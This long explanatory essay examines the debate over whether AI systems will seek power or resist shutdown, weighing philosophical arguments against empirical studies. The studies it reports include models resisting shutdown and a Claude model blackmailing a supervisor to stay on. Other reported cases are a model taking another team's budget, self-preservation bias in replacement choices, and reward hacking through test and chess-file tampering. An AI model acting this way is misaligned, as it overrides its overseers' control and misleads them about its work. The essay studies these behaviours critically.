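Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some formal support for the other side. Free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average, whatever it wants, and money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal. But something can be useful when free and still not be worth pursuing. Gallow had already joked that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they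 want, but most don't try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failing.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad, also a philosopher, builds on this distinction between what would help an agent and what it will actually do. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that machines will disempower humanity, one would have to show that they want power enough, and care little enough about the consequences, to do it.

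His cleverest objection is to how Turner's method counts reward functions. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave and where it can only do things like count sheep. By Turner's method, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland.

Suppose, for example, that the parcel-sorting machine has ten ways to be off, each with a different coloured light, and can choose the colour. There are now 13 possible outcomes, and one of the ten "off" outcomes has the highest score in 77% of the shuffles. The extra lights change the count from strongly against shutdown to strongly in favour of it, without making the machine any safer.

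Turner's defenders could accept this result, in which case the danger has an easy fix. Or they could say that any sensible machine would treat the ten lights as versions of the same thing. That is surely right, but it means that the number of states in a model is a poor guide to how a real machine would behave. Thorstad has found a real weakness, but it affects the percentages more than the coffee example, where the robot has to stay on to fetch the coffee however many states anyone counts.

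He also doubts that shuffled goals are relevant to a machine whose goals somebody has chosen. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have preferred the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime.

Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this. They wrote that some shuffles are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they thought designers might still find it hard to write one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

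How far the argument reaches depends largely on how the machine gets its goals. If an engineer writes an objective by hand, such as "fetch coffee" or "make money", it will usually give no value to obeying a shutdown request, because the engineer was thinking about something else. This can happen without an unlucky shuffle, and it is the case Russell had in mind. A language model that has absorbed a great deal of human moral talk is more like the case of Thorstad and the old lady, provided that the model acts on what it has absorbed.

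### What an agent wants overall

Thorstad's companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), examines shutdown itself. He points out that an agent may have many goals, and that staying on might help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Nobody can therefore predict what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and how much weight it gives to each. The self-preservation argument also has to cover cases in which the agent's own actions would cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have.

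This is correct, but it is a bigger problem for people who think disaster is almost certain than for Russell. In the coffee arithmetic, respect for people's wishes would be a penalty for interfering with them, and a large enough penalty would make the robot leave the switch alone. Russell was trying to build such machines, and he and Thorstad disagree about how hard that is.

Thorstad also answers Krakovna and Kramár. He argues that modern AI systems carry lessons over to new cases in a similar way to people. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because it is a new kind. He therefore finds it implausible that every goal consistent with training is equally likely. But simple systems have sometimes learned the wrong lesson. In one game Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

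Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or prevent people from pressing it. He proved that, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, it will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it expects a better outcome that way, and will press the button itself if it expects a better outcome from shutting down. It would leave the decision to people only if it had no preference between the two outcomes.

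Thorstad objects to the assumption that the agent cares only about the outcome and not about whether it has interfered with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat the things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. A request to shut down also suggests that people have noticed a danger. That is a good reason to obey only if the machine cares about what people are worried about, and a robot that cares only about coffee does not.

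Carissa Cullen and colleagues built on Thornley's work by training simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life. In one grid game, an agent can press a button that extends play from two steps to five. An ordinary agent often presses it to collect more coins, whereas Cullen's agents choose the length of the game at random. Thorstad objects that this makes them much less useful, since a longer life often lets an agent do more good.

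### Thirteen models and a shutdown message

None of the theorems can show what trained models do. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 leading language models for shutdown resistance, in what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive study of it so far. They gave each model a series of maths problems and, partway through, told it that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

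The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they specified that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else.

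Thorstad finds the high rates unsurprising because the researchers had told the models to do a task and given them no reason to treat shutdown as more than an interruption. But Russell predicted almost exactly this for a robot told only to fetch coffee. The next result supports LeCun's position, since adding one sentence almost completely fixed the problem in two of the three models.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the models. They gave three leading models a strong instruction to allow shutdown and explained that complying meant carrying on and asking for the next problem. The models stopped resisting completely. They also didn't resist when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped.

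The second of these results is strong evidence against a survival instinct. Such an instinct would not make a model more cooperative when it learned that a better system was about to replace it, but a goal of getting the problems solved might. However, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published their results in July 2025, the month before OpenAI released GPT-5, so their three models can't be the three that resisted most in Schlatter's study. Their explanation may not cover Grok 4, which kept resisting after the researchers gave it clear instructions.

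In the most notorious test, which came from Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave a Claude 4 model access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can produce the feared behaviour. But the scenario resembles a thriller, so it's hard to tell whether the model was behaving as it would in a real workplace or playing the part that the story seemed to call for.

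### Ordinary office work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid dramatic scenarios. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks on a simulated computer, such as keeping an online service running on a tight budget or finishing an analysis before the machine running it shut down. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which was against the rules in most of the task's eight versions. Each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

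The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking it in 17% of their runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models combined. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate:

| Change to the task | Effect on how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The approved procedure cannot work | Rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210 |
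| The rules are vague | Rose by 4.8 percentage points |
| The rules allow the shortcut | Rose by 6.2 points |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it no longer helps | 7.6 points lower than when it was allowed and helped |
| The prompt describes the stakes as critical | No change |

The models were much more likely to take the shortcut when they needed it to finish the job, but even then they took it in only 18% of runs. They almost never took it when it was useless. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. In a separate review of the runs, the researchers judged that 83 of the 86 cases were genuine attempts to finish the task by a shortcut. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved procedure first.

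In one of the budget tasks, the approved steps still left the service short of money. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, took the missing amount from another team's budget and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

About a fifth of the 86 cases behind the headline rate came from versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so they were not disobedience. Some of the tasks also had nothing to do with the model's own survival, and taking another team's money is better described as cutting corners than as self-preservation. The tasks were short and had no real users, unlike the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs in which a model clearly mentioned that it might be in a test, but they could not rule out that others had noticed and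 not mentioned it.

They concluded that usefulness was part of the cause, but found no direct evidence of "coherent strategic planning against user interests".

### The same model on both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models differently, by looking for inconsistency in their answers. Asking models directly is not much use, because companies train them to deny that they want to survive. The team told a model that it was the system currently in use and asked whether a slightly better one should replace it. Then they gave the same model the same test scores, told it that it was the proposed replacement, and asked again. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the old system when told it was the old system, and switching when told it was the new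 one.

The team tested 23 models on 1,000 such scenarios, and 13 of them had rates above 40%. The highest was a version of Grok 4, at 77.7%, and the lowest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 3.5%. A model answering at random would score 25%, but it would reverse itself just as often in the opposite direction, and such reversals were extremely rare. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two points better. Models in the old system's role tended to invent drawbacks of switching and dismissed them when playing the replacement.

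The bias persisted in another version, in which the researchers told six models that the old system was more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code. Rates ranged from 31% to 78%.

These striking figures may measure something other than self-preservation. The prompt assigned the model a role, and a good lawyer who argued each side in turn would also get a high score. Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral judge with no role. It often preferred the old system when the difference was small, so some caution about switching was reasonable, but it shifted to the new one as the difference grew. To separate self-preservation from loyalty to a role, they would also need a version in which the model argued for a product and its own existence was not at stake.

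A low rate does not necessarily show good judgement either. When the researchers used real product names and test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any rival as its replacement, including some with worse scores.

### Three explanations

A model that avoids shutdown might be doing so for at least three reasons, and they have different implications for the 2019 debate.

| Explanation | When the behaviour should appear | Who was right |
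|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from the task | When staying on or breaking a rule helps to finish the job, and not otherwise | Russell, since this is how his coffee robot works |
| Imitation of human text | When the situation resembles one in which a person, or an AI in a story, would fight to survive, even if that doesn't help with the task | Not LeCun and Zador, who overlooked a route by which human drives could reach machines |
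| Habits from training | When anything stands in the way of a kind of task that training rewarded the model for finishing | Each side in part: nobody built in a survival instinct, but rewarding success produced something similar |

*Instrumental Choices* fits the first explanation well. The models took the shortcut when it was useful, usually after the approved procedure had failed, and they generally connected it to the task in what they wrote. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results also fit, because a model whose only goal was the maths would lose little if a better model replaced it.

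A trained habit would look much the same as a reasoned decision to avoid shutdown. Companies train models on huge numbers of tasks and reward them for finishing, so a model could learn to push past whatever stops it without working out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing. Such a habit would probably be easier to train away than a conclusion the model could reach again in each new situation. A single instruction sharply affected the behavior of GPT-5 and o3, which suggests that the motive, whatever its cause, was not very strong in those models.

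The two-role experiment doesn't fit Russell's mechanism at all. The model's task was to give good advice about software, and one that cared only about doing so would have a self-preservation rate of zero. Giving models more time to reason lowered the rate, in one case from 70% to 38%, when reasoning from the task ought to make a real instrumental goal clearer. (Some models may simply have realised that they were in a test. When the researchers told one reasoning model so, its rate fell from 33% to 20%.)

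Imitation explains some of the details better. Models resisted more when told the new system was a competitor, and less when told it was an updated version of themselves, although neither description changes which system is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor 89% of the time but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, even though Claude had the stronger test results. People are also often loyal to their own side, and the models learned from what people write. But the researchers could not tell whether the models' loyalty came from that text or from companies tuning their models to favour their own products.

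The argument from evolution fails if imitation even partly explains self-preserving behavior, although LeCun and Zador were right that no machine had evolved a fear of death.

A test of whether a model resists shutdown through reasoning or habit would need to give it a goal unlike any it had met in training. Staying on would need to help the model achieve that goal in half of the runs and make no difference in the rest. If the model resisted shutdown only when staying on helped, and did so more reliably as its reasoning improved, that would be strong evidence for Russell's argument.

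## Would an intelligent machine understand what people meant?

Rodney Brooks and Melanie Mitchell both objected to Russell, for different reasons, that a machine intelligent enough to overpower a person would also understand what people wanted. A robot sent to get coffee, for example, would know not to disable its owner to protect the cup, because nobody wants coffee that much.

### Brooks and the paper-clip machine

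In a short essay for Edge in 2015, Russell described a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. He wrote that it might invent incredible technologies while turning all the matter it could reach into paper clips, but that its decisions would be "just plain dumb". Brooks (2017) quoted that sentence in an essay on why people make bad predictions about AI, withholding Russell's name "as an act of generosity".

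Brooks replied that no such program could exist in "any version of the real world". He thought a program able to outwit human society in pursuit of goals people had given it would have to understand the problems it was causing them. In an earlier Robohub essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, he had argued that a malevolent machine would need an intention to do harm and an understanding of human motives, and that deep learning did not give machines intentions.

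He did accept that simple software can have a badly chosen objective. For example, after he bought an airline ticket, websites kept showing him advertisements for tickets to the same city. But he didn't believe such a fault could survive in a very capable machine, because technology develops gradually. Long before anyone built a machine that wanted to get rid of us, he wrote, there would be belligerent machines, and before them there would be grumpy and merely annoying ones. People would adjust the machines, and the world around them, along the way.

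Gradual development is a safeguard against faults that show up early. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by behaving well. Later it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which serves the same goal better. Every earlier version would have passed inspection, so nobody would have met the grumpy machine first. The story shows only that this could happen, but that is enough to make gradual development an unreliable safeguard.

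### Mitchell on goals that nobody can insert

Mitchell (2019) wrote *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an opinion piece for The New York Times, in reply to Russell's book and an article he had written for the same newspaper. She picked out his example of a superintelligent climate-control system. People tell it to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and it concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Russell had warned that if we insert the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than us, "we lose".

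Mitchell thought nobody could "insert" an objective into such a machine. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that one can't easily separate its reasoning from its emotions, desires and sense of self. She expected that building a machine with general intelligence would take many decades, if not centuries. If people ever built one, its objectives would develop, along with the rest of its intelligence, from being embedded in human society. She thought common sense and social judgement would restrain it, because general intelligence can't exist without them.

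Mitchell also doubted that a machine could combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. She relied on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". He pointed out that our neurons perform elaborate calculations, but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell admitted that she could not prove her view.

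Hofstadter's guess has held up well. A language model working without tools can get a long multiplication wrong, although the chips it runs on do trillions of multiplications a second. But Mitchell's inference from Hofstadter fails, because with tools the same model can get the exact answer by writing and running a short program, as a person would use a calculator.

Mitchell's claim about goals is more important, but con artists are a problem for it. A good con artist has excellent social judgement, acquired by growing up among people, and uses it to steal from them. Mitchell could fairly say that most people who grow up in a society absorb its values as well as its common sense. That is a reason for some optimism about machines that learn from people, but it doesn't support her claim that general intelligence is impossible without such values.

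### Any goal with any intelligence

Russell used the orthogonality thesis to answer the idea that intelligence brings the right goals with it. According to the thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A machine could be extremely good at all three even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

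Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Part of the support comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could believe that its plan would kill people, and even that killing people is wrong, and still carry it out because none of its desires concerned people. Russell wrote that Hume had "refuted" the idea that intelligence produces good goals. "Refuted" is too strong, because philosophers still disagree about Hume's theory.

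Bostrom was more careful and argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Beliefs might sometimes motivate action, but a strong enough existing desire could override them. Or a machine might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate action.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström lists what would have to be true for intelligence to guarantee good behaviour. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination a "Tall Order". He is sceptical that objective moral truths exist but accepts that all three conditions might hold, though few people would want to rely on that as a safety measure.

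Häggström was replying to Vincent Müller, Bostrom's partner in the 2012–13 survey, and Michael Cannon. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they argued that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the claim that it could have any goal assumes a narrower, instrumental kind, so the two premises can't be combined. The objection has force if general intelligence includes the ability to question one's own goals. Even then, a machine that questioned its goals might decide to keep them, and skill at planning alone could be enough to take over an electricity grid.

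A more serious limit of the thesis is that it concerns only what is possible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which nearly any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. The weak version is much easier to believe, but we can infer very little from it about the machines people will actually build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI defend the weak version and then talk as if hostile machines were likely.

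Russell's example of a self-driving car shows both the strength of the thesis and this weakness. The car doesn't start refusing addresses as its driving improves, because the passenger's choice of destination is independent of the car's skill. But driving well includes stopping for pedestrians, and a good car should refuse an address at the bottom of a lake. It would refuse because engineers had worked on that, which is Russell's point. This also gives Brooks some support, because engineers do work on such problems, and nobody would call the car a good driver if they hadn't.

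### Did Russell's reply to Brooks assume what it had to prove?

Russell answered Brooks by name in 2019. He wrote that a program like the one Brooks described was not only possible but "inevitable", given how Brooks had set up the problem. His argument went like this:

1. Brooks supposes that the best plan for achieving the goals people set would cause problems for those people.
2. The problems must therefore involve things that people value but left out of the goals.
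3. The machine judges plans only by its goals, so it may know about the problems and still have no reason to avoid them.

The second step has a small gap, because the goals might include people's safety but give it too little weight. That possibility doesn't help Brooks's argument, since the result would be just as bad.

The third step assumes a machine built on the standard model, with a fixed objective that determines everything it does. Brooks disputed this assumption, predicting that engineers would never build a machine of this kind that was also clever enough to subvert society. He had not said that one was logically impossible, but Russell treated his prediction as a claim about what can exist and refuted that instead.

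In 2019, reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error to earn reward, accepted any reward signal an engineer supplied, so Russell could reasonably ask how making them cleverer would change that. His reply is a sound warning about one method of building machines, but it doesn't show that every highly intelligent machine would have this flaw. Brooks argued that a clever machine would understand the harm it was doing, but he never explained why understanding would make it stop.

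### Understanding, objective and behaviour

The two sides could talk past each other so easily because the debate ran together three different claims:

- Understanding: the machine can state what people want.
- Objective: what the machine pursues matches what people want.
- Behaviour: the machine does what people want.

A con artist understands what people want but pursues something else. Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing machine behaves well for years despite having a bad objective. A machine with a good objective can still behave badly because it is incompetent or somebody has tricked it. Brooks argued that an intelligent machine would understand what people meant, and assumed that it would also have a good objective and behave well. Mitchell thought a machine's objective would develop along with its understanding. Russell granted that a machine could understand people, but denied that this would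 fix its objective.

Language models now plainly understand what people mean, at least for ordinary requests. Any current chatbot, asked how to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels, will talk about clean energy and forests, and it can explain why killing everyone would not count as a solution. Chatbots usually behave sensibly too. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that what we ask for is evidence of what we really want, but "not ground truth". He said a good robot would have told King Midas that he didn't want everything turned to gold, "maybe just a few choice objects", and a chatbot would probably give Midas the same advice.

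The objective is much harder to check because nobody writes a language model's objective down as a line of code. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and they can't yet tell from those numbers what objective, if any, the model has.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports Mitchell. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and that language models pick up human values together with human knowledge. On this view the paper-clip machine is highly unrealistic, because it requires an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

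*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, partly supports both sides. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humans. Training on one narrow task had shifted many of its apparent values at once, so those values do seem to be linked, as Mitchell would expect. But the model could still converse and write programs. A modest amount of training had made it behave badly while leaving most of its intelligence intact, which Bostrom said was possible.

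### Do sensible chatbots count against the old warnings?

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that machines do understand what people mean. He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had written about a genie that is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and might do it by throwing her out. Soares had used the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes.

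Barnett agreed that none of them had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he said they had thought it would be hard to produce a function that takes a description of an outcome and reports how good it is by human standards, in a form that engineers could use. He argued that GPT-4 was close to being such a function, because anybody could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. He concluded that this part of the problem had turned out to be easier than they had expected, though he did not say that GPT-4 cared about the answer.

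Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences, and that complex human values made this harder because there was more to get right. Another commenter pointed out that a very short program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger can't follow a fast machine's reasoning, whereas a language model can be part of the machine.

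Barnett was right that something had changed. His post quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitting that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science. Because language came first, researchers can study machines that understand instructions while those machines are still fairly weak. Yudkowsky counted the central role of language models as a small reason for hope, though he thought the opacity of deep learning was a much bigger reason for worry.

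Yudkowsky's distinction still holds on the main issue. A program that judges outcomes well helps only if a more powerful system acts on its judgements and doesn't learn to fool it.

### What Russell expected machines to learn from books and films

Barnett's criticism hardly applies to Russell. In a 2015 essay for Edge, Russell gave reasons for optimism about teaching machines human values. One was the large amount of evidence about what people do and how others feel about it, in "most of what has been written, filmed, or observed directly". Another was that learning values did not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.

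He repeated the point in his 2016 article for Scientific American, adding that algorithms able to understand such records would be much easier to design than superintelligent machines. Companies would also have a commercial reason to make the effort. If one household robot cooked the family cat for dinner because it didn't realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighed its nutritional value, nobody would buy household robots.

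This was a good forecast. Machines learned a great deal about human values from text, and later from pictures and video, before anyone had built a superintelligence. Russell had wanted a machine to treat the records as evidence of what people value and to make satisfying those values its whole purpose. A language model instead first learns to predict the records, so it learns to imitate dishonest people as well as good ones. Russell had warned in the same article that some people are "just plain evil" and that machines should not emulate them. To deal with this, companies train the model further, using people's ratings and written principles to favour some of what it has learned over the rest.

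In 2015, Russell hoped that a machine would hold "an extended conversation with us" about what we really want before taking any serious action. That hope is further from coming true now that companies sell agents that work for hours and may ask no questions.

### Following the letter of a task

If understanding what people meant were enough to make a machine do it, a model that knew what its user wanted would not cheat. Several experiments have tested this, mostly with programming tasks. They use these tasks because a computer can score them, so a model can find ways to get the score without doing the work.

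In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that o3, then OpenAI's most capable public model, exploited the scoring system in about 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering problems. Once, when it was supposed to write a faster program, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that instead. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this kind of solution, and it answered no every time. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR attributed the difference to the scoring code, which o3 could usually see in the first set but not in the second.

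Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told models to win against a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its attempts. In one of them it reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and altered the file that recorded the position of the pieces. This is a clear example of a machine that recognises the difference between what a request literally says and what was meant by it, but follows the literal wording.

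*ImpossibleBench* (October 2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, used programming problems whose automatic tests contradicted the written description, so a model could pass only by departing from the description. In one version GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem, because a human programmer might also assume that the test was right and the description out of date. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on a simpler set of problems but helped much less on a harder one.

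A model might also know that its user would object but not think about it while working, as people sometimes do. In December 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to write a separate confession after each answer, rewarding the confession only for honesty. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it just 4.4% of the time on average. It had been able to recognise the violations all along, or could at least learn to, but this had not stopped it from committing them.

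These results refute the simple version of the objection, that a machine able to understand a request will carry it out as intended, but they don't show machines pursuing anything as alien as paper clips. Training had taught the models to get a pass mark, and the damage was a spoiled experiment. The rate of cheating also varies widely between models, and two of the ten in Wiedermann-Möller's office tasks never took the shortcut. Brooks would recognise the pattern, since people found the annoying machines and complained, and some later ones were better. That kind of correction depends on somebody catching the cheating.

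## Would builders put in adequate safeguards?

LeCun assumed that competent builders would catch such faults. In the Facebook thread, he wrote that Russell's killer coffee robot belonged to "a fantasy world" in which people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he agreed was true, but he asked why anybody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

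LeCun had already pointed out that the robot loses its motive once it has delivered the coffee. Elsewhere in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he proposed five kinds of protection:

- Safeguard terms: parts of the objective that penalise harmful behaviour.
- Correction: a way to add new terms when a machine does something bad that nobody foresaw.
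- Training: a part of the objective that a machine's handlers can teach, as parents teach a child, without rewriting any code.
- Physical weakness: even a superintelligent machine has a size and needs, so people can attack it. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- Defender machines: a second machine built only to neutralise the first. LeCun thought it would win "every time" with similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

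The comparison with brakes is weak because a car does not look for ways to keep moving. Its brakes have to overcome only momentum, which an engineer can calculate. If a machine maximises an objective, its safeguards also have to withstand its search for the highest-scoring plan, and that search will find any easy way round them.

LeCun's other examples from transport showed more accurately how safety develops. He expected mistakes with AI and recalled that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people, before investigators traced the fault to metal fatigue. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the first Model T. So competent builders sometimes leave out safeguards because they don't understand a danger or don't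 expect customers to pay. They also learn from accidents, and flying is now very safe. That is a good reason for optimism about any failure that people can survive and study afterwards.

### A penalty with a gap beside it

Suppose engineers take LeCun's advice and give the coffee robot a safeguard term that subtracts 1 from its score for harming a human. They don't think to add a penalty for blocking the off switch, so blocking still lowers the score by 0.01, as with Zador's force field. The coffee is still worth 1, and there is still a 5% chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way.

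| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.95 × 1 | 0.95 |
| Harm the human | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Block the switch | 1 − 0.01 | 0.99 |

The safeguard term does make harming the human the worst plan, but the best plan is to block the switch, so the robot blocks it.

The engineers can fix this by adding a penalty for blocking. If the penalty is above 0.04, carrying on becomes the better plan, and with a penalty of 1, blocking is worth −0.01. So LeCun was right that a simple term can remove a particular bad behaviour once somebody has thought of it.

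A penalty of 0.05 is enough in this case, but it would be too small if people became suspicious and the chance of shutdown rose to 15%. Carrying on would then be worth 0.85 and blocking shutdown 0.94. The list may also still have gaps. If the robot can lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, and doing so lowers its score by only 0.02, that plan is worth 0.98. The engineers could instead forbid anything that makes shutdown less likely, but that would rule out making good coffee, because people are less likely to switch off a robot that pleases them.

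Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, objected that there are too many such caveats to add them all to an objective. In a hypothetical design with 20 gaps, engineers with a 95% chance of finding each one have only a 36% chance of finding them all. At 99% for each gap, the chance is 82%. Real engineers would do better because finding one gap would help them find similar ones, but a machine that searches for the best plan could exploit a single gap they missed. Mallah also thought that people had strong economic reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

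LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every bad effect of an objective, and Russell accepted that people can sometimes reset a bad one. They disagreed about whether people would find the dangerous gaps while they could still change the machine.

### Repairs, attacks and defenders

Most gaps in a robot's objective would leave time to fix them. If a robot spills coffee on the carpet because nobody penalised spills, its owner will notice and the engineers can add a penalty. A gap that lets the robot block its off switch is worse because the robot can also prevent the repair. A new objective that values coffee less is as bad as a partial shutdown by the robot's present objective, so the robot has a reason to avoid both. LeCun was right that engineers can modify a machine's firmware, but only while they have access to it and the machine isn't trying to keep them out.

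His point about physical weakness is sound for a robot, or for a program in a data centre that its owners can disconnect. It is less reassuring for software that has copied itself to many computers, as his own example of viruses shows. Soap and heat destroy many viruses, but people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, because a virus exists in so many places at once.

Defender machines could benefit from being specialised, since specialised programs often beat general ones. A chess program on a phone, for example, will beat most chatbots. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, while in computer security the defender has to protect every way in because the attacker needs only one. When Bengio described the defenders as military robots, LeCun answered that they would be more like police, with authority over AI systems and not over people. That would make them less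 frightening, but somebody would still have to give them a good objective.

### Who was right about Facebook's clicks?

Rossi asked in the thread why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time", Russell replied. One of his examples was a photo-labelling program that minimises its total number of errors, and so treats every error as equally bad. In 2015 Google's program had labelled Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and a friend as gorillas. Russell also cited fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit, an example he credited to the inventor Danny Hillis, and social media that chooses posts to maximise clicks.

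LeCun, who worked for Facebook, answered that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He said that about two years before the thread, it had also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. It had limited clickbait and begun to favour posts shared by friends over posts directly from publishers.

Russell wrote that this "makes my point for me". He argued that Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one, and had given that objective to a system that was not very clever but was extremely powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found the story "unremarkable", since bad side effects had appeared and people had corrected them.

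Both had a point. The example counts against LeCun's claim that only stupid people would give a powerful system a bad objective, because Facebook's engineers did so and were not stupid. But they also replaced the objective, as LeCun said builders would.

The replacement had problems too. In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts likely to start conversations among friends and family. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that the company's own researchers had found the change rewarded outrage and that political parties were adapting their posts to it. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. For a time its formula had counted an "angry" reaction as five likes, and the company did not cut that weight to zero until September 2020. LeCun's method of correction worked in the end, but it took years, while billions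 of people used the faulty versions.

### Do feed algorithms make people more extreme?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that a social media algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to change its users as well as please them, because people with extreme political views are easier to predict. He repeated the idea in his BBC Reith Lectures. According to Computing's *Social media*, he said the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "in order to maximise its own reward".

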